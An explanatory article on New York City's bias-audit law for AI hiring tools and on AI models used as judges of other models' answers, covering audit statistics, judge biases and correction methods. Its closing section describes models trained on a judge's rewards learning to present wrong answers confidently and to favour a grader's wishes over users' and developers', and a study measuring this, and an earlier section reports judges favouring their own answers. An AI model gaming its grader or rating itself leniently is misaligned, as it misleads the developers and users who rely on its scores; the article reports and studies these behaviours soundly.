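Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor calculate each year how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. This check is much simpler than the Dane County trial, which followed defendants for two years to see whether a risk score improved judges' decisions. *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded to the law, describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

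The law dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that the law applies to jobs in the city and to remote jobs associated with an office there. Employers must notify applicants of what the tool assesses, what data it uses, and how to request another process. They don't have to grant that request unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

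### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*).

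DCWP's rules interpret "substantially" narrowly. They cover an employer that relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including a person's decision. Two employers can therefore use the same software even though only one needs an audit.

For example, two companies both combine a program's score out of 10 with an interviewer's score out of 10. The first gives the program 60% of the weight and the second gives it 40%, so only the first has to commission an audit. But the official weights don't show how much influence the program has. If the second company's interviewers give everyone a 6 or a 7, while the program's scores run from 1 to 10, the interview can change an applicant's total by at most 0.6 points and the program can change it by up to 3.6. The program then largely determines who gets the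 job, even though the law doesn't require the second company to audit it.

*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. The European right concerning solely automated decisions raises a similar question about how much a person must contribute.

### What the auditor calculates

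The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. If the tool picks people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward or receive a given classification. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) then requires a comparison with the most selected group:

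impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The calculation for scoring rates is the same. Here is an invented example of a tool that recommends applicants for interview.

| | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 33 | 22% | 0.73 |

Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. This tool falls below that threshold, though it would have reached 0.8 if it had recommended three more women. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

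The guideline does not account for sample size. In the example, a tool that treated men and women identically would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. With a hundred times as many applicants, selection rates of 30% and 27% would pass the guideline with a ratio of 0.9, even though a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The impact ratio is also lenient when a tool rejects few people. If 98% of men and 80% of women pass, the ratio is 0.82, even though the tool rejects women at ten times the rate of men.

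Scoring rates can hide differences at the top of the scale. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If nine of the ten highest scores belong to men and the employer interviews only those ten people, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

Auditors have to compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, but not ages or disabilities. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they publish the reason and the group's figures. *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for indigenous groups.

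An employer may also rely on an audit that pools its data with data from other employers using the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, a ratio of 0.6. At the other companies in the pool, it selects 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 32% and 30%, so the published ratio is 0.94.

### Equal rates and good choices

Equal selection rates don't show whether a tool chose the best applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 30 in each group would do the job well, three tools could each select 30 men and 30 women but differ in how many of those 60 strong applicants they pick.

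| Tool | Good workers among the 30 men chosen | Good workers among the 30 women chosen | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best applicants | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Chooses at random | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Finds the best men but chooses women at random | 30 | 9 | 1.00 |

The last tool rejects 21 women who would have done well, but no men who would have done well. The employer may then notice that the women it hired do worse than the men and blame the women. An auditor who calculated only impact ratios would find nothing wrong.

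Auditing the tool alone also misses what recruiters do with its output. If the tool recommends 30 men and 30 women, and recruiters then hire 10 of the men and 4 of the women, the tool's ratio is 1 but the ratio for hiring is 0.4. Smaller differences build up too. The chance of being hired is the chance of passing the first stage times the chance of passing the next, and so on, so when the same group does best throughout, the impact ratios multiply:

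overall ratio = ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

If a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 and the recruiters who then choose among its candidates have a ratio of 0.90, the overall ratio is 0.77. That is below the four-fifths guideline, even though each stage meets it. Seven stages at 0.95 each would give an overall ratio of 0.70.

Auditing a whole pipeline takes more data. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a seven-stage, partly automated public employment service. The audit used about 497,000 records matching candidates to vacancies. Similar overall selection rates across groups concealed differences by salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

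Recruiters can also make a tool's results fairer. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could look through a list of AI recommendations before searching for candidates themselves. Their measure of how evenly men and women were represented took qualifications into account, unlike a plain impact ratio. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and recruiters who first looked at the AI's list produced the fairest lists.

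The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed or its industry, so some of the difference may come from the kind of job. The search system also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which many employers don't do. Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies eventually hired.

### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched in late 2023 for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

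The missing audits don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some don't use such tools, and others have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, because it depends on how much weight managers give the tool. The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer obeyed the law.

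The audits that employers published look very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. These ratios come from just 13 distinct reports, and employers could choose what to post. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

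Employers have a reason not to publish poor results. A poor ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination, whereas failing to publish risks only a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, if the city notices. Suppose 50 of 100 audits show a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish one of those and 30 of the others. Someone reading the published audits would conclude that 97% of tools met the guideline.

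In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. Among 32 companies that both offices examined, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations and DCWP found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

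If each possible violation involved a different company, the Comptroller and DCWP disagreed about at least half of the 32 companies. Cohen's kappa would then be at most about 0.06, hardly better than chance. DCWP probably missed violations, though the disagreement alone doesn't prove it, because the law may not have covered some of those companies. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Complaints can't reveal these violations either, because applicants who don't know about a tool have no reason to complain.

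According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP committed to adopting most of the review's recommendations. The main change in 2026 has therefore been the prospect of stricter enforcement, and the rules themselves appear unchanged since 2023. State legislators have proposed bills that would close the gap for tools that only advise managers and would let applicants sue vendors as well as employers. In neighbouring Connecticut, a law in force since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

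### AI interviews and what happened to the people hired

A randomised experiment can show whether a hiring process finds people who stay in the job, which the city's audit doesn't measure. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. PSG randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

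| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Job offers | 1,179 (8.7%) | 3,904 (9.7%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.6%) | 2,653 (6.6%) |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.6%) | 2,172 (5.4%) |

AI interviews led to 12% more offers per applicant, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed a month later. PSG's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to match them or do worse.

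After AI interviews, 56% of offers led to at least a month's work, compared with 53% after human interviews. That share should have fallen if recruiters had simply become more generous. Among people who started, 82% stayed for a month in both groups, so the gain in lasting jobs came from more offers and more people turning up. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% improvement in retention among people who had started the job, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

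As in Dane County, random assignment makes the comparison fair, even though nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have stayed. But staying employed for a month is a modest measure of success, even in an industry with high turnover. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

The AI's interviews were more thorough. Half of them covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. But recruiters who interviewed an applicant also judged that interview, whereas a recruiter judging an AI interview was hearing it for the first time. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those higher scores. Some of the benefit might therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge. PSG could test this by having recruiters judge recordings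 of their colleagues' interviews.

About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people, but only 14% of those invited completed it. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had supplied the data.

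A New York employer using this system might not need an audit, even though the voice agent affected who got a job, because the agent gathered information and left the scoring to recruiters. A smaller experiment, *Better Together* (2025), also found that information from AI interviews helped recruiters. Finalists chosen using this information passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often. This is weaker evidence than job outcomes, because a final interview is another human judgement.

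### When the tool's advice is biased

Local Law 144 mostly exempts tools that only advise, which makes sense if the people they advise correct the tools' mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this when the advice is racially biased. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 simulated hiring tasks for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read the résumés of five men and choose three to interview. The researchers matched the quality of the competing résumés and used names and membership of student and cultural groups to suggest each candidate's race.

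Participants saw no AI recommendations in one task and balanced recommendations in another. In two others, the simulated AI favoured either white or non-white candidates, moderately in one task and completely in the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés.

People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. HR Dive reports that people given moderately biased advice matched its bias, while those given severely biased advice were only slightly less biased than the AI. Which group the AI favoured made little difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor could be influenced by them.

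This is a clear case of automation bias, though the design probably made it stronger than it would be in a real office. The candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and someone with four minutes and no strong preference might reasonably let it decide. The experiment doesn't show that recruiters would pass over an obviously better candidate. But equally good candidates are not unusual in hiring, and if the AI breaks every tie against the same group, that group loses many jobs.

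Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. This effect is useful but too small to rely on when the tool is badly biased. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve the problem.

The experiment supports auditing the tool, because participants followed its recommendations so closely that its impact ratios would have given an auditor a good idea of how biased the final choices were. The experiment also suggests that New York's exemption is misplaced, because an employer can avoid the audit by giving managers the leading role on paper, even though managers who behaved like these participants would pass on the tool's bias. The Danish recruiters did better, but they could search for other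 candidates and weren't limited to a short list. A sensible law would require audits of both the tool's recommendations and the choices people make after seeing them, even if the tool only advises.

### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, though most of them rent their tools from vendors that control the models and training data. A federal lawsuit in California may help settle whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

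In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims in the case, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. These included claims under California's employment discrimination law, according to Morgan (2026) in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*.

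On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to reject wider group claims based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that employers switch on and configure the features themselves and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that the court would therefore have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective.

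Workday's argument about configuration is partly persuasive, because the same software has very different effects if one employer ignores a score and another rejects everyone below a cutoff. But if recruiters tend to copy recommendations, as in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the software may still influence a decision when a person makes the final choice.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applicants for most jobs get one of those outcomes. If older applicants succeed 2% of the time with the feature and 4% without it, nearly all of them will report rejection or silence in both cases, even though the feature has halved their chances. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants,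 both at employers with the feature and at those without it.

Nobody in the case has made that comparison. According to Workday, the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data the company handed over don't include it. A New York audit wouldn't have included it either, since these audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether applicants can sue as a group, not whether Workday discriminated. If she rules for Workday, people could still sue individually, but few could afford the statistical evidence for a claim over one rejected application. If the group claims survive and the applicants eventually win, vendors would have a strong reason to test their tools for bias, including age bias, across all their customers. A ruling that Workday was not the employers' agent would leave more of the responsibility with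 employers, who often can't inspect the models they use.

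## AI models that grade other AI models

Companies that develop AI models test each new version on thousands of questions, often producing too many answers for people to grade. They therefore use an AI judge, an AI model that grades the output of another AI model. Typically, the model being tested answers the questions and the judge checks each answer against written criteria. People grade a sample of the same answers to see how far they can trust the judge. The developer then uses the total scores to decide whether to release the model, or uses the grades to train it.

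People still choose the questions, write the criteria, decide how much each one is worth and set the standard for release, but they have less influence on individual grades. In the Texas school tests, a marker's score replaces the engine's, but people who check an AI judge usually only measure its errors, which stay in the total unless someone corrects for them.

### How HealthBench's grader compares with physicians

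HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a Chinese medical test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. The model GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Each criterion is worth from −10 to 10 points, and those with negative points describe things the answer should avoid. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

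Suppose a question has three criteria: 7 points for recommending an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication, and −5 for giving a wrong dose. An answer that recommends an ambulance, doesn't ask about medication, and gives a wrong dose earns (7 − 5)/10, or 20%. If the judge misses the dosing error, the same answer earns 70%.

To check a grader, researchers use 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Two to five physicians labelled each pair "met" or "not met", according to *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models. The measure of agreement is the balanced F1 score. For each label it is:

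F1 = 2 × cases where both gave the label / (cases where the judge gave it + cases where the physician gave it)

The balanced score averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If a physician labels 80 of 100 answers "met" and a judge labels all 100 "met", they agree on 80% of the answers. But the F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so the balanced score is only 0.44.

The researchers then compare each physician's labels with those of the other physicians who saw the same answer, which shows how well a human grader would do on the same test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries of medical information, repeated the comparison for GPT-4.1 on 3,000 examples. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applied it to another model and quoted the original result.

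| Grader | Grader with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original result | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1, repeated on 3,000 examples | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with each other. This is good evidence that it can stand in for one physician on this task but, as with essay marking, not that it judges better than people do. The check also covers only 34 general criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus, while most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one question.

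Good agreement with physicians doesn't guarantee the right total score. Gemma-4-31B agrees with physicians almost as well as GPT-4.1 does, yet it scored the model gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full HealthBench test and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. *MeditronFO* found that the difference varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove it. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge awarded them.

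### Testing for order, length and wording

A researcher can test an AI judge for bias without knowing the right grade by changing something that shouldn't matter and counting how often the verdict changes. But some judges also change their verdicts when they get the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract those chance changes. For example, if a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when two answers swap places and 4% when the same prompt is repeated, the excess is 8 percentage points.

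In one test, seven AI judges compared pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024, but never more than 6 points for five judges from 2026. This well-known order bias has therefore almost disappeared from ordinary text judges, though *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges of images and text still had it.

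Order bias also affects typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found it in all eight they tested. It can be remedied by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. This doubles the cost, which before doubling is typically about 1/37 of an ordinary judge's.

To test for length bias, researchers pad one answer without adding anything useful. One of the 2024 judge models rewarded padding, but all five from 2026 penalised it, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalised padding would have looked accurate.

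When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%. When they added one to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. The models were avoiding the citation in both cases, so a good test adds an irrelevant feature to each answer in turn.

Tone still affects both kinds of judge. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be due to clarity rather than tone, because a language model rewrote the answers and may have made them less clear.

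Evaluators should also test whether rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdicts on the same answers. Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test on the typed decision models by arranging the same text in three layouts, and about 5% of verdicts changed. One model, Clef Flash, gave the same verdicts when it received a prompt twice but changed 9% of them when the layout changed, so repeating prompts alone would not have revealed the instability. Evaluators should therefore try several reasonable versions of the instructions and report how much the total changes.

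### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may rank its own model's answers first because they really are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The measure is:

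self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is 2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions.

This slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer, because the other judges also promote theirs. When a judge moves its own answer up one position, the other seven move down by an average of a seventh of a position. The measured gap is therefore 8/7 of the actual shift. The actual shift is about 1.07 positions, which is still a lot in a ranking of eight.

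Hiding the authors' names didn't prevent the bias, and revealing them made it very slightly weaker. A model may rank answers higher when they contain the facts and style it would use itself. The other seven judges aren't a reliable standard of medical quality, so the study can't show which ranking was right. But a judge is less likely to detect the tested model's errors if it would make the same ones.

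Precise criteria help less than one might expect. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether code passes a test. They looked only at failed criteria and calculated:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

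A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of other models' failures has a ratio of 2. On coding tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. High accuracy may contribute to such a ratio, because the judge catches nearly all of other models' mistakes but misses the kind it makes itself. On a test of following simple instructions, most judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1.

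On HealthBench, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. Pombal and colleagues measured this bias against a majority vote of five judges, since no program can check whether medical advice is good. The bias especially affected criteria that deduct points, where missing a single error can raise an answer's score from 20% to 70%.

A majority vote among judges from different companies reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Using a single judge from another company may not be enough either, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that work in similar ways to them. HealthBench's grader comes from OpenAI, which also uses the test on its own models. In one comparison, however, that grader gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a lower score than Google's Gemma gave it as a judge.

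### Correcting the total for the judge's errors

If people have measured how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the total. Here sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The reported pass rate combines good answers that the judge rightly passed and bad ones that it wrongly passed:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

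Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms with the true rate gives:

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + 1 − specificity

and therefore

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If 500 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 450 of them and 150 of the 500 bad ones, which adds up to 600, or the observed 60%.

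*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with the same error rates overstates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below 75% and understates it above that. The judge also understates improvements, so a real gain of ten points raises the reported rate by only six.

The correction adds uncertainty because dividing by 0.6 enlarges any sampling error in the reported rate by two thirds, and because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If the judge grades 10,000 answers, the reported 60% has a margin of error of about one point. If people measured the judge's error rates on 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected 50% has a margin of about nine points. Having the judge grade more answers would barely reduce that margin, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers that people checked.

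The developer could have used those 200 human grades alone. If the answers were a random sample, the margin would have been about seven points instead of nine. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. The correction is most useful when a developer can measure a judge's errors once and use the results for many models.

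Correcting a judge's scores for its error rates can make a comparison between models less accurate if those rates differ between the models. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's chance of passing an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct, and is the same in the checked sample as in the test. Suppose models A and B both answer half the questions correctly, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge wrongly passes 30% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's. It passes 60% of A's answers overall and 70% of B's. If the developer measures the error rates on A's answers and uses them for both models, the corrected scores are 50% for A and 67% for B, which widens B's false lead from 10 points to 17.

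Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in real data where an AI judge ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

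Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model. A value near zero means the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and a clear difference between models means they shouldn't share a correction. The values for the biology questions were 0.09 and 0.38. A clear difference is a useful warning, but the lack of one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. The values for the mathematics questions didn't differ clearly, and the shared correction still turned a lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

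The formula also fails if the judge reports no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that looked for defects in conversations with working customer-transaction systems. In one batch, the judge reported none, but people confirmed 23. For that batch, the formula gives an estimated defect rate of zero or less.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades every answer, people grade a small random sample, and the average difference between human and machine grades in the sample corrects the machine's total:

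estimate = machine average on all answers + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the checked answers

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 of them, the judge passes 61% and people pass 51%, so the judge's pass rate in the sample is ten points too high. Subtracting ten points from 60% gives an estimate of 50% for the share people would pass across all 10,000. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which adapts the method to search results, describes the approach as accepting judges' bias and correcting for it.

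A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on all the answers and on the checked ones:

estimate = human average + λ × (machine average on all answers − machine average on checked answers)

With λ = 1, this is the first formula rearranged. A lower λ gives less weight to an unreliable judge, and λ = 0 gives it none. For the judge in the earlier example, the best λ is about 0.6. The table shows the approximate margin of error for each method with 10,000 machine grades and 200 human ones, about half of them on good answers.

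| Method | Expected estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | 60% | 1.0 |
| Error-rate correction | 50% | 9.1 |
| Human grades alone | 50% | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 6.1 |
| PPI++ | 50% | 5.5 |

PPI++ makes the 200 human grades about as informative as 315 would be on their own. This gain is useful but modest, and much of it depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, even the simpler version of the method would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points.

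This correction's main assumption is that the checked answers are a random sample of those in the test. If people check mostly difficult answers, on which the judge is unusually generous, the correction will be too large for the rest. The correction can also fail if the share of good answers differs between the sample and the test. The error-rate correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

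Each new model normally needs its own human sample, which costs more but avoids the mistake of sharing one correction between models. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points, three times the true figure, so it didn't fully correct for such a poor judge.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for deciding whether a model may replace an annotator, a person who labels individual cases. The test removes one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. It requires at least three annotators, and the paper recommends 50 to 100 cases.

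Suppose three physicians label 100 answers. Researchers compare the first physician and the model with the other two physicians. The model agrees with those two better on 15 answers, the first physician agrees better on 20, and they tie on 65. A tie counts for both, so the model does at least as well on 80 answers and the physician on 85. The researchers then subtract an allowance for the model's lower cost from the physician's score. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 20 points for experts. The physician leads by only 5 points, and a lead this small would be unlikely if the true lead were 20 (t-test, p = 0.006), so the model wins against this physician. The researchers repeat the comparison for each physician, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them after a correction for running several tests.

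In this example the model passed the comparison although the physician did slightly better. The test measures whether the model is good enough for its price, and a hospital might reasonably choose a much smaller allowance than 20 points. A model also scores higher when it agrees with the other annotators, whether or not they are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the best-scoring possible model always gives the majority's label.

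The procedure needs the same people to label many of the same cases, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of cases with three human labels each, replaces one label per case with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. Disagreement may grow by up to a tenth of its level among the humans. For example, if the human agreement score is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by up to 0.04. The model passes if the fall stays within that limit in at least about 95% of the draws.

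Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 datasets with at least one version of the prompt, but no model passed on the other four. A model's general quality is therefore a poor guide to whether it can replace people on a particular task.

Counting only each model's best prompt raised the pass rate to 47%. Some of that rise may be luck, because a model tested with up to five prompts has more chances to pass by accident. Anyone who chooses a prompt this way should choose it on one set of cases and run the test on another.

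On one image dataset with independently known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. People were right 94% of the time on this dataset, so the result is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right.

The test works less well where people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when the human agreement score fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. A model can also pass by following the largest group of annotators and ignoring a smaller group with different views. If the smaller group's views matter, researchers need to run the test separately for each group.

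### When grades become training rewards

A developer can also use a judge's grades as rewards, so that training makes highly graded behaviour more common. The judge's errors then affect what the model learns, and measurements of those errors can go out of date.

Suppose the judge in the earlier example passes 30% of plainly written wrong answers but 60% of confident ones. During training, the model learns to write its wrong answers confidently but doesn't get any more answers right. The reported pass rate rises from 60% to 75%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives (0.75 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, which is also 75%. The developer would see a large improvement in both figures, although the true rate is still 50%. To detect the problem, people have to grade a fresh random sample of answers after training.

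A model may also learn something more general than a few tricks, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even against the wishes of its developer or users. This is hard to notice because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published a test for it in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

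They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learns that graders like a certain style of code and users dislike it, and the other copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often they use the style:

gap = rate when the grader likes the style − rate when the user likes it

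A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version changed only the model's beliefs about what one party wanted, and it failed because models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. Putting two parties' wishes in conflict solved this. The researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one the developer's leadership. It usually identified which party each was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

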